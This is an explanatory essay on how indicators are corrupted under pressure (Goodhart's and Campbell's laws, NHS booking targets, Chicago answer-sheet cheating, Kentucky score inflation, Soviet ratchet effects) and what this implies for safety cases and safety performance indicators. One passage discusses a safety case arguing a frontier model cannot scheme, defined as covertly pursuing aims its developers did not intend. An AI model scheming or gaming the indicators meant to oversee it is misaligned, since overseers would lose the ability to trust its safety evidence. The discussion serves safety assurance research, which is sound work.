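# How performance indicators become corrupted under pressure, and what this means for AI safety indicators

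## Indicators, targets and safety cases

A performance indicator, also called a metric or measure, is a quantity that people use to judge something they cannot measure directly. For example, they use exam results to judge what pupils have learned, and injury rates to judge how safe a refinery is. Governments and companies use indicators to run large organisations, and often attach rewards and penalties to them. This gives whoever produces the figures a reason to improve them whether or not anything else improves. Economists were describing the results in Soviet factories by the 1950s, and later writers found much the same in central banks, schools and hospitals. The problem now matters to safety engineers too, because developers of self-driving cars use indicators to check that cars on the road are still as safe as the developers argued before release. Some safety researchers want the makers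 of the most advanced AI models to do the same.

### A target for seeing the doctor

In the early 2000s the British government had the goal of letting people in England see a general practitioner without a long wait. Nobody can measure every aspect of access to a doctor, so the government used a proxy, an indicator that stands in for the goal. The indicator was the share of patients whom a practice offered an appointment within two working days, and the target was 100%. A target is a value of an indicator that someone has to reach, with consequences for missing it. Health bodies that missed key targets risked a published rating of zero stars, and their chief executives risked their jobs.

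Many practices responded by refusing to book any appointment more than two days ahead. A patient who wanted to see the doctor the following Thursday had to ring back on Tuesday. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites a survey in which 30% of patients said their practice did not let them book three or more working days ahead. One survey cannot show how many practices already had such a rule before the target, but the target clearly gave them an incentive to have one, because a practice that takes no later bookings does not have to explain any.

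Those practices' records could all have been accurate. The practices had engaged in *distorted behaviour*, which means changing what one does to improve an accurate figure at the expense of the goal. In *misreporting*, the recorded figure doesn't match what happened, because someone left events out, moved them into another category or made them up. A receptionist who logged offering a caller a Wednesday slot without having done so would be misreporting. Distorted behaviour and misreporting are both forms of *gaming*, which means improving an indicator or its reported value without a matching improvement in the goal.

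The difference affects which checks will detect the problem. An auditor can find the phantom Wednesday slot by comparing the appointment book with what callers were told on the telephone. At a practice that refuses advance bookings, however, every entry can be correct. To find the problem there, someone has to ask patients whether they can book ahead, which the indicator doesn't measure.

### Goodhart's law and its relatives

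In the early 1970s many central banks chose to control inflation by steering the quantity of money. There are several ways to measure it, depending on which bank deposits are included alongside cash. Each country tended to pick the measure whose past relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust might have explained some of that, but Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that year that a regular pattern in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes."

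In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018), Goodhart calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Some of the pattern he noticed can occur without anyone reacting to a target. If a bank picks the relationship with the best past record out of several, part of that record was probably luck and will not last. Goodhart's own explanation, however, is that people affected by a target change their behaviour to meet it. He adds that the authorities who set a target want to show success, so they may also change their own conduct or ignore manipulation they notice. Later users of the law often omit this point.

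Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives a more everyday example. Suppose sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would achieve very little, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. The correlation in the data held under the customs of the time, and the policy changes those customs.

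Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on audit in British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is easier to remember than Goodhart's, which described a tendency in statistical relationships. It is also a stronger claim, because it rules out a target that distorts an indicator somewhat but leaves it useful. Evidence is needed to decide which version fits better, and the answer may differ between hospitals and software.

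The related Campbell's law includes a second harm. The more heavily people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more they corrupt it, and the more it also distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted the failures into four kinds, according to why the proxy and the goal come apart:

- Regressional: choosing whatever scores highest also selects noise, the part of the score that has nothing to do with the goal, much as a basketball team that drafts on height alone (an example from Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*) gets tall players who are not always the best ones.
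- Extremal: hard optimisation pushes the proxy to values far outside the range in which it tracked the goal.
- Causal: someone acts on the proxy although the proxy never brought about the goal, as with the rings.
- Adversarial: people or systems with goals of their own exploit the proxy.

Public management scholars use another set of names for how managers respond to targets. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, take three of them from the history of Soviet planning. In the ratchet effect, managers hold back performance because a good result this year raises next year's target. In the threshold effect, performance clusters around the target, since nobody gains much by exceeding it. Output distortion means meeting the target by letting important but unmeasured things get worse. These names overlap with the four variants. The doctors' booking rule is an output distortion,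 and it is also adversarial because the practices had aims of their own.

### Safety cases, and why they go stale

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and car-making, health care and other industries have since adopted it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Unlike a checklist, which records which good practices a developer followed, a safety case has to explain why those practices and the resulting test results show that the system is safe enough. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing.

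A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it down into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. The case depends on assumptions about who will use the system and how, which safeguards will be working, and how long the conclusions will hold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a possible safety case for an AI model that anyone with a free account can use. Its top claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause serious harm, even if it tried. This is broken down into claims about particular dangerous abilities, which are supported by test results and reports from outside testers. Its assumptions include a margin for improvement after release, which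 covers a year of better prompting and better supporting software, plus some further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

Some real safety cases lack such an expiry condition. Google DeepMind published a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and sufficient awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked how long that conclusion would hold. Situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth also make a product more useful, so the developer would be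 working to increase the abilities whose absence the case relied on. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in the case what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

A system can also move away from its safety case even when no new version is released. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call this "practical drift" and give the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate from sensor images how far it is from the runway centreline. To free the runway sooner in clear, dry weather, operators might let the aircraft stray a little further from the line, or wait longer before switching the network off when it performs badly. Each change contradicts a claim in the original safety case. No accident follows, so nobody treats the change as a violation, and the next relaxation comes more easily. The aircraft looks as safe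 as before while the risk goes up. Denney and Pai stress that nobody is trying to subvert safety, and compare the drift to keeping up with motorway traffic that is moving above the speed limit.

Even a developer who notices a change may struggle to tell what it affects. The requirements, arguments and test results in a safety case depend on one another, and *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes the "ripple effect" by which one amendment forces many others. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on advanced AI for treating the safety case as a document for release, whereas engineers in older industries expect to maintain it from early design until the system is retired.

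A *dynamic safety case* is one that its owners update with operating data while the system is in use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) sets out the idea with an aviation example. Denney and Pai's later version has a static part, which holds the arguments and the model of the system's safeguards, and a dynamic part made of measurements. Links between the two parts show which claims a change in the measurements affects. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a study of robots that work alongside people, describes practical applications of dynamic safety cases as scarce.

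### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires *safety performance indicators* (SPIs). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard's definition, under which an SPI is a metric that is "supported by evidence" and is compared with a threshold in order to "condition a claim" in the safety case.

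Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain each part of the definition. "Supported by evidence" means that the values are measured, not calculated from theory. The threshold is needed because a measurement alone doesn't show whether performance is good enough. If a camera misses 1% of the objects in front of it, whether that is acceptable depends on what the car's other sensors detect. An indicator "conditions a claim" if crossing the threshold means that the claim is false and the safety case needs repair. A quantity that has no threshold or isn't tied to a claim is not an SPI, even if it is useful. For example, how smoothly a car takes corners matters to passengers, but it may have little to do with crashes.

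*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from simulated driving. A neural network detects traffic cones in camera images so that the car can recognise roadworks, and the claim is that it detects them well enough. In a test before use, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, about 4%. The indicator is the share of nearby cones that the network misses in each video frame, and a frame counts as a violation if that share is 0.5 or more. A monitor counts violations over windows of ten frames, and the count raises or lowers confidence in the claim.

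If every frame contains three cones and the network misses one each time, the monitor's indicator stays at 0.33, below the threshold, although the network is now missing nearly eight times the share it missed in the test. A frame with no cones scores zero and counts as a success, so an hour on a motorway without cones produces a perfect record without testing the claim. The monitor can count missed cones only because the road is simulated and the software has a list of every cone on it. On a real road, engineers would need another way to find out which cones the network missed.

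Behind these particulars lies a point of logic. Write C for the claim and S for "the indicator is on the safe side of its threshold". The standard ties them together in one direction:

$$\neg S \Rightarrow \neg C$$

S can still be true while C is false. Ratiu and colleagues state that an SPI catches only some of the ways its claim can fail. They add that the safety case for a complex system contains too many claims for engineers to give each one an SPI, so some claims have none.

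SPIs come in two types. *Lagging* indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as collisions. *Leading* indicators track precautions and early warnings, such as the number of pedestrians that one of a car's sensors failed to detect. UL 4600 does not accept a set of lagging indicators alone. Lagging indicators of rare failures can take years to measure. For the taxiing aircraft, Denney and Pai propose a lagging SPI of at most one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations, and a fleet that made 1,000 a day would need almost three years to reach a million. Leading indicators provide evidence much sooner, but their value depends on a prediction that can be wrong, for instance that fewer missed pedestrians on one sensor will mean fewer collisions. The standard therefore recommends that developers compare predictions based on leading indicators with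 later lagging data, and recalibrate.

Crossing an SPI's threshold costs money, because the responses that Ratiu and colleagues list range from lower speeds and a smaller operating area to grounding the whole fleet. The threshold therefore works like a target, and the company that would bear the cost may also be the one that chose the threshold and collects the data.

Bevan and Hood described the resulting problem in English health care. When a service reports that it has met its target, the government cannot tell which of four things has happened. All may be well. The service may have improved what the target covers while neglecting other things. It may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, as the doctors did. Or it may have missed the target and hidden this in the data. Engineers reading a safety indicator face the same four possibilities, and the empty motorway and the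 drifting aircraft suggest others in which nobody is gaming anything. What besides safety could keep an SPI on the safe side of its threshold?

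## School test scores and Campbell's law

American schools provide unusually good evidence of both misreporting and distorted behaviour, because many states have results from two tests of the same subject, one with consequences for schools and one without. If scores rise only on the test with consequences, something other than learning has probably raised them.

The psychologist Donald Campbell set out what people now call Campbell's law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on how to tell whether government programmes work, and used school tests as an example. The more people use a number to make social decisions, he argued, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these "two laws", one that the indicator becomes less accurate and the other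 that the work it tracks gets worse. Later writers often keep only the loss of accuracy. For example, ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, an article for educators, quotes Campbell in full and then restates him as saying that higher stakes make a measure less valid.

Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence. Once the scores become the goal of teaching, he wrote, they lose their value as indicators and also distort education. His main case was an experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to how much each child's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions that would be on the final test. They defended this by saying the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test. Most people found this scandalous,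 but Campbell noted that they still disagreed about whether coaching pupils on similar questions from other tests was acceptable.

Sometimes a single act does both kinds of damage. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Campbell cites research by Jerome Skolnick, who found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. A false confession inflates the clearance rate, and it also gives a burglar a shorter sentence in exchange for improving the police's figures.

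Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". He put the laws forward "at least for the U.S. scene", but he thought the problem might be universal, because a large literature described similar harm from production goals in Soviet industry. His anecdotes show that corruption happens, but not how common it is or whether it increases with pressure, as his wording "the more" implies.

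### Campbell before Goodhart

Campbell's paper on the law came after Goodhart's 1975 remark about monetary targets, but Campbell had already published both halves of the idea in 1969. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) warned that once the public used records as indicators, officials would, for political reasons, change how they kept those records. He also expected the indicators to replace the problems they stand for as "the goal of social action."

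One of Campbell's examples was Chicago, where recorded petty thefts jumped after Orlando Wilson reorganised the police. Wilson had predicted the jump, because patrolmen had been leaving many complaints out of the records and his reforms included better record-keeping. The number of recorded murders hardly changed. Campbell concluded that some measures are much easier to corrupt than others.

Campbell returned to the subject in a paper he drafted for two conference talks in 1971, published two decades later as *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (Campbell, 1991). In it, he expected indicators to change in validity once decisions depended on them. He also presented a version of the 1976 paper in Hungary in May 1974. Manheim and Garrabrant write that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence", and Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that Campbell and then Goodhart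 noticed the problem independently. The 1969 article makes the case for Campbell's priority fairly strong, although he had not yet stated the idea in the form that people now quote.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In the 1990s and early 2000s, Chicago's public schools gave pupils a multiple-choice exam called the Iowa Test of Basic Skills every May. Until 1996, teachers and parents mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. The district then began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading. If a school on probation didn't improve enough, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign all its staff. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades also had to reach minimum scores to move up a year. School staff handled the answer sheets after the exam, officially to erase stray marks and darken faint answers.

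The economists Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, used test records from 1993 to 2000 to estimate how often staff had cheated. They looked for classrooms with two signs of cheating at once. One was a large jump in scores that didn't last. Let $g_t$ be the rank of a class's average gain among all classes that year, from 0 to 1, and $g_{t+1}$ the rank of the same pupils' gain the year after. The measure was

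$$\text{SCORE} = g_t^2 + (1 - g_{t+1})^2$$

A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next gets about 1.71, and a class in the middle both years gets 0.5. Pupils with a very good teacher may also make a large gain, but they should keep more of it the following year.

The other sign was a strange pattern of answers. A teacher who fills in the same run of questions on many pupils' sheets leaves identical strings of answers. Jacob and Levitt looked for such strings, for classes whose answers were unusually similar overall or much more similar on some questions than on others, and for pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

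Either sign can occur by chance, and among ordinary classrooms the two had only a slight tendency to occur together. Among the classrooms with the oddest answers, though, short-lived jumps in scores were much more common. Jacob and Levitt calculated how many classrooms would have shown both signs if the slight tendency had continued, and attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that staff cheated on at least one of four subject tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year, depending on the cutoff used to classify a classroom as suspicious.

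The true figure was probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets, changing three answers for a quarter of a class, their method caught the change only 4% of the time. When they changed six answers for half the class, it still caught fewer than 60% of cases. They also didn't count teachers who seemed to have filled in blank answers at random, a practice they thought was quite common.

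The best check on the method came in spring 2002, when the district let them retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the exam, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The 39 classrooms they most suspected of cheating in reading had gained 28.8 points since the previous spring, about twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain fell to 12.6. Classrooms with large gains but normal answers had gained 20.6 points in reading, and 21.1 on the retest. In mathematics, these classrooms kept 25.5 of their 28.8 points. Randomly chosen classrooms lost about two points, so retesting alone cannot explain the 16-point drop in the suspected classrooms.

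The study also supports the claim in Campbell's law that corruption increases as more depends on an indicator. After 1996, cheating increased in low-achieving classes, which were most at risk under the new rules, but not in average or strong ones. For a class one standard deviation below the mean, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65, compared with an average rate of 1.1%. The district did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years, though it had threatened to. Within the suspected classrooms, staff were also less likely to alter the answer sheets of pupils whose scores didn't count in the official results.

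### Kentucky's two reading tests

*Score inflation* is a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in the learning they are meant to measure. Cheating causes some of it, but narrow teaching can also cause it, even when nobody cheats. A test covers only a sample of what pupils should know, so teachers can raise scores by concentrating on the part it usually covers.

In the early 1990s Kentucky began holding schools accountable for their scores on a new test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). The state designed KIRIS to measure skills similar to those tested by the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no consequences for schools. Daniel Koretz, a researcher on educational testing, told Education Week (2008) that scores on the two tests should therefore have moved more or less together. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade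 reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but fell slightly on NAEP.

Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, asked Kentucky teachers what explained the first score gains at their schools. The teachers gave much more credit to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills, though they also reported changes in their teaching that went beyond coaching. State scores kept going up, and White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, reports gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics.

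Kentucky was an early and striking case, and later studies covered many more states. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite a study by Ho of 26 states between 2003 and 2005, after a federal law had required every state to test its pupils and intervene in schools that didn't improve enough. Over those two years, state test scores rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations more than NAEP scores, which is enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. A separate study of four states by Jacob found a gap of the same size.

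Narrow teaching may not explain all of such a gap. Cheating on the state test would widen it, and the two tests may cover different material. Pupils may also try less hard on NAEP because it doesn't count, but if their effort is equally low every time, this lowers all their NAEP scores without changing the trend. In Kentucky, coaching is the most likely main cause of the early gap, based on what teachers reported.

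### Two schools with the same gain

Suppose a mathematics syllabus has ten equally important topics, but the state test always takes its 40 questions from the same five. Last year the pupils at two schools, Northside and Southside, knew half of every topic, so both schools averaged 20 out of 40. This year both schools report an average of 28.

At Northside, the lessons haven't changed, and the pupils know what last year's pupils knew. After the test, the staff changed eight wrong answers on each sheet to correct ones. At Southside, nobody altered the answer sheets, but the teachers spent most of the year on the five tested topics. Their pupils now know 70% of the material in those topics and only 20% of the material in the other five.

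| Average score out of 40 | Northside (altered answers) | Southside (narrow coaching) |
|---|---|---|
| State test last year | 20 | 20 |
| State test this year, as reported | 28 | 28 |
| Same kind of test, supervised retest | 20 | 28 |
| Test covering all ten topics | 20 | 18 |

The supervised retest reveals the cheating at Northside but finds no problem at Southside, although Southside's pupils know less mathematics overall than last year's did. The Chicago retest could likewise detect altered answer sheets, but a class that had gained through narrow coaching for the Iowa test would probably have kept its gain. Some of the classrooms that Jacob and Levitt classed as having good teachers may therefore have been more like Southside.

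The remedies also differ. At Northside the district can replace the false 28 with the true 20 and keep staff away from the answer sheets in future. Jacob and Levitt thought that safeguards like those on American college entrance exams could greatly reduce such cheating at a relatively low cost. They also found that classes whose own teacher gave the test were about 50% more likely to show signs of cheating, which is a reason to worry about safety indicators when a company collects the data on its own cars. Even at Northside the district has to act quickly, because if the school has already used a false score to promote a child who can't do the work, correcting the record doesn't reverse the promotion.

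At Southside, an auditor has no false score to correct. A broader test would reveal the problem, but someone would still have to teach the pupils the half of the syllabus they mostly missed. To prevent a repeat, the state could vary the topics on the test so that teachers can't predict them. Manheim discusses secrecy and randomisation, among other strategies. These two make it risky to teach only five topics, but they don't stop anyone from changing answers after the test.

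Campbell wanted people to study how frauds come to light and build those methods into the system. In Texarkana an outside evaluator discovered what the contractors were doing, and in a later experiment in Seattle the teachers' union acted as the watchdog. He also thought that using several imperfect indicators would help, although he acknowledged that another scholar doubted it. More radically, he recommended that evaluators judge programmes but refuse to judge individual administrators or pupils, partly because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage the evaluation. That would reduce the temptation at both Northside and Southside. It would also defeat much of the purpose of school accountability, since Chicago's probation policy was meant to put pressure on particular schools.

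### Evidence of real learning

Defenders of accountability can reply that the pressure also makes schools teach better. Jacob and Levitt cite six earlier studies suggesting that such policies may raise achievement, and others that found schools neglected untested subjects and placed more pupils in special education. Higher scores on the high-stakes test wouldn't show whether teaching had improved, because those are the scores in doubt. Low-stakes tests like NAEP provide more useful evidence.

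Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, but critics pointed out that the state had left more pupils with disabilities out of the 1998 test. Lauress Wise used the excluded pupils' KIRIS results to estimate what they would have scored on NAEP, and recalculated the state average as if the exclusion rate had stayed at its 1994 level of 3.9%. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the recalculated gain was as large as the one first announced. So Kentucky's children probably were reading better by 1998, even though the early KIRIS gains had been misleading.

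That doesn't prove that accountability caused the improvement, because Kentucky made many other school reforms at the same time. Other results were weaker. According to the Hoover Institution's *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System*, a critical account, the state's average on the ACT, a college entrance exam, stayed flat through the 1990s. Most of Kentucky's NAEP scores rose slightly, but by less than in other states.

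More recent gains in early reading are harder to dismiss, but also harder to explain. The education news site Chalkbeat describes a study of states that had adopted a full set of literacy policies, including reading coaches, teacher training and a rule that holds back weak readers. Several years later, their fourth-grade NAEP reading scores had risen by four to five points. Coaches and training may have produced much of that gain. But holding back weak third-graders also changes which children take the fourth-grade test and how old they are, so part of the gain could occur without better teaching.

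Pupils in a school system can learn more while the official scores exaggerate how much more. The evidence from schools therefore fits Campbell's wording better than Strathern's statement that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Jacob and Levitt's estimates imply that staff did not seriously alter answers in most Chicago classrooms, and the average gap between state tests and NAEP was modest. But parents in Kentucky in 1994 who saw only the KIRIS results would have concluded that fourth-graders' reading was improving fast, when NAEP showed no improvement.

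## Soviet production plans and the ratchet effect

Teachers in Chicago and Kentucky had reasons to push scores up. Soviet factory managers also wanted to reach their targets, but they had a reason to keep their results down, because planners raised the next year's target after a good year.

The Soviet state owned the factories and gave each one an annual plan for how much to produce. Linz's encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect* puts a manager's bonus for fulfilling the plan at 40 to 60% of monthly salary, with more for exceeding it. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009) cites the economist Joseph Berliner's finding that a factory director whose monthly output fell 1% short lost the whole bonus, usually worth 20 to 50% of basic salary.

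Planners did not know how much each factory could make, so they set its target by taking its past output and adding an allowance for rising productivity, a practice called "planning from the achieved level". *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect* (Hwang, 2018) explains that a superior can treat past performance as the least a subordinate can do. After a very good year, planners raised the factory's target but did not supply more materials to match, so the bonus became harder to earn in later years.

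Suppose a factory has a target of 1,000 tractors but could make 1,250. If it makes 1,250, next year's target may be close to that number, and one late delivery of steel could then cost the manager the bonus. If it makes 1,050, the manager gets this year's bonus and can expect a manageable target next year. Nove wrote in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958) that a wise director fulfils the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent", which Bevan and Hood quote in their definition of the ratchet effect.

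According to Linz, some managers with spare capacity saved materials for the following year or traded them to other firms for cash and favours. Others made extra goods, left them out of their reports, and stored or sold them. These managers understated their results, unlike the staff in Chicago, who inflated theirs by adding correct answers. Managers also ordered more materials than they needed and kept asking for new investment. New capacity did not count towards a factory's plan until a state committee had certified it, and by then the manager usually had another project under way.

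### What an extra unit is worth

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a manager who weighs the reward for good performance now against the harder targets that follow. A simple version of the model shows how much of the reward is left after accounting for those targets.

The manager receives a bonus of $b$ for each unit above target and loses $b$ for each unit below it. If the target in year $t$ is $T_t$ and output is $y_t$, planners set the next target by adding a fraction $\lambda$ of the excess:

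$$T_{t+1} = T_t + \lambda\,(y_t - T_t)$$

They may also add a fixed increase every year, but the manager can't affect that, so it makes no difference to the calculation.

Suppose the manager produces one extra unit this year, and in later years produces what he would have produced anyway. He gains $b$ now. Next year's target is $\lambda$ higher than it would otherwise have been, which costs him $b\lambda$. His output next year then exceeds the target by $\lambda$ less, so planners add less to the following year's target. That target is still higher than it would have been, but by a smaller amount. The increase shrinks by a factor of $1-\lambda$ each year, and after $k$ years it is $\lambda(1-\lambda)^{k-1}$.

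The manager cares less about money he will lose later. With a discount rate of $r$, a rouble lost in $k$ years counts as $1/(1+r)^k$ roubles today. The total cost of the extra unit is therefore

$$b\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)^{k-1}}{(1+r)^k} = \frac{b\lambda}{r+\lambda}$$

because the terms form a geometric series that starts at $\lambda/(1+r)$ and shrinks by a factor of $(1-\lambda)/(1+r)$. Subtracting this cost from the bonus leaves the effective reward:

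$$b - \frac{b\lambda}{r+\lambda} = \frac{b\,r}{r+\lambda}$$

If $r = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the effective reward is $0.1/0.6$, or one sixth of $b$. For a bonus of 60 roubles a unit, the losses look like this:

| Years after the extra unit | Increase in target (units) | Bonus lost (roubles) | Value today (roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 27.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 15 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
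| 4 | 0.0625 | 3.75 | 2.6 |
| All later years | 0.0625 | 3.75 | 2.1 |
| Total | 1 | 60 | 50 |

The manager gets 60 roubles and expects to lose the equivalent of 50, so he will make the extra unit only if it causes him less than 10 roubles' worth of trouble. Without the ratchet, he would accept up to 60 roubles' worth.

The increases in the target add up to exactly one unit, so the manager eventually pays back the whole bonus. In effect, planners have given him an interest-free loan. He gains only because he prefers money now to money later. If he valued both equally ($r = 0$), the extra unit would be worth nothing to him. A smaller $\lambda$ delays the repayment and so increases his gain, which is half of $b$ at $\lambda = 0.1$.

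Soviet managers who fell just short of the target lost their whole bonus. This gave them a strong reason to reach 100%, while the ratchet discouraged them from going much further. In *The Ratchet*, Keren, Miller and Thornton analysed the standard Soviet bonus scheme and found that the ratchet typically, but not always, leads a manager to produce below capacity.

### Evidence from shops and laboratories

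There is no record of how many tractors a factory could have made but didn't. Berliner and other Western scholars relied on the Soviet press and on émigrés, many of whom knew of events only secondhand. Evidence from other settings helps show whether people hold back. Hwang cites a study of retail chains by Bouwens and Kroos, in which store managers who had sold well in the first three quarters made less effort in the last one, and then easily met the next year's target.

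In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments where employers could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. The effects almost disappeared when the experimenters introduced competition in the labour market. An employer has more to lose by punishing good performance if workers can take a better offer elsewhere, which Soviet managers could not do because the state was their only possible employer.

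The effect is not universal, even in firms that base targets on past results. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) show in *The Ratchet Effect* that tests used in earlier research can find a ratchet effect where none exists. In their own study, senior managers who performed well tended to see the next period's target as easier, the reverse of what a ratchet would produce. The pattern was stronger where firms could make more credible long-term commitments.

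### Short stays and broken promises

A manager who expects to leave soon will not have to meet the higher targets. In the example above, a manager who leaves at the end of this year keeps the full 60 roubles, while one who stays another year keeps 32.7. A ministry could exploit this by moving its managers often, but a manager who is about to leave also has less reason to maintain the machines.

The other way to weaken the ratchet is for planners to commit to leaving targets alone. A reform that began in 1971 went partway towards this. It let a factory choose its own target, with a bonus formula that planners were supposed to keep fixed for five years. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, shows why the formula encouraged honesty. Suppose the planners suggest a target of 100 units. The factory's bonus rises by 10 roubles for each unit it adds to the target. It then gains 7 roubles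 for each unit it produces above its chosen target and loses 13 for each unit by which it falls short. A factory that knows it can make 110 units does best by choosing 110 as its target, which adds 100 roubles to its bonus, compared with 70 if it chooses either 100 or 120.

This removed the incentive to understate capacity at the start of a plan. But factories still suspected that performing conspicuously well would bring a heavier burden in the next plan, and Weitzman thought the longer delay would reduce this problem but not remove it. Grigoriadis, in *The Socialist Economic System*, a set of university lecture slides, concludes that self-chosen targets failed in practice because planners then set higher ones. Linz reports that the ratchet also persisted under perestroika, the reform programme of the late 1980s. The government lengthened the plan period to five years, but bonuses still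 depended mostly on annual targets.

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, explain why such promises are hard to keep. A planner would always gain from being able to make a binding commitment about how targets will change. But once a factory has shown that it can produce more, the planner is free to break the promise and has an obvious reason to do so. A new planner may also not feel bound by the old one's promise. Knowing this, some efficient factories pretend to be inefficient. Freixas and colleagues also cite work by Bengt Holmström showing that committing in advance to a rule for revising targets can work better than a fixed scheme, even though the rule creates some ratchet effect.

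### One target for everyone

Planners could also stop the ratchet by giving every factory the same target, since a factory's own results would then hardly affect its target for the next year. Bevan and Hood point out that this makes threshold effects worse. If the target is 1,000 tractors, a factory that can make 1,250 has little reason to make more than 1,000, and one that can make only 900 may give up. Basing each factory's target on its past output would put pressure on the stronger factory again, but would also give it a reason to hide how much it can make.

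In principle, planners could avoid both problems by abolishing targets and paying a fixed amount for every unit. Weitzman objects that a planned economy needs to know in advance roughly what each factory will make. If a steelworks produces much less than expected, the factories that use its steel have to stop, and unexpected extra steel may be of little use to anyone.

### Supervisors who shared the figures

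Managers who could not reach a target sometimes reported goods they had not produced, which Russians called *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Berliner's informants told him that making up a figure outright was rare and dangerous, but that managers often "borrowed" output from the next month to meet the current month's plan. The ratchet probably helped keep such frauds small, because planners who believed an inflated figure would base the next target on it.

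A factory's customers would notice goods that never arrived, so the manager often needed their help to conceal the fraud. Many supervisors also had reasons to help. Local party and government officials won promotion, or at least avoided criticism, by reporting that the farms and factories under them had smoothly fulfilled their plans. An official who exposed a false report would have damaged his own record. Harrison adds that superiors often couldn't tell whether someone had broken the rules for personal gain or to get the job done, and that they risked losing a loyal and experienced manager if they punished too quickly. Goodhart's remark that authorities may ignore manipulation because they want to show success fits these officials.

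The most notorious case began after December 1958, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, promised enormous increases in meat deliveries, and Khrushchev publicly endorsed the promises. Farms slaughtered much of their livestock, including horses. Officials counted the same meat more than once as it circulated between provinces, and reported future deliveries as if they had already happened. Everyone from the farms to Khrushchev had a stake in the figures. People could see that they were not getting the promised meat, but officials covered up the failure for a while. Larionov shot himself, and the scandal became public in January 1961.

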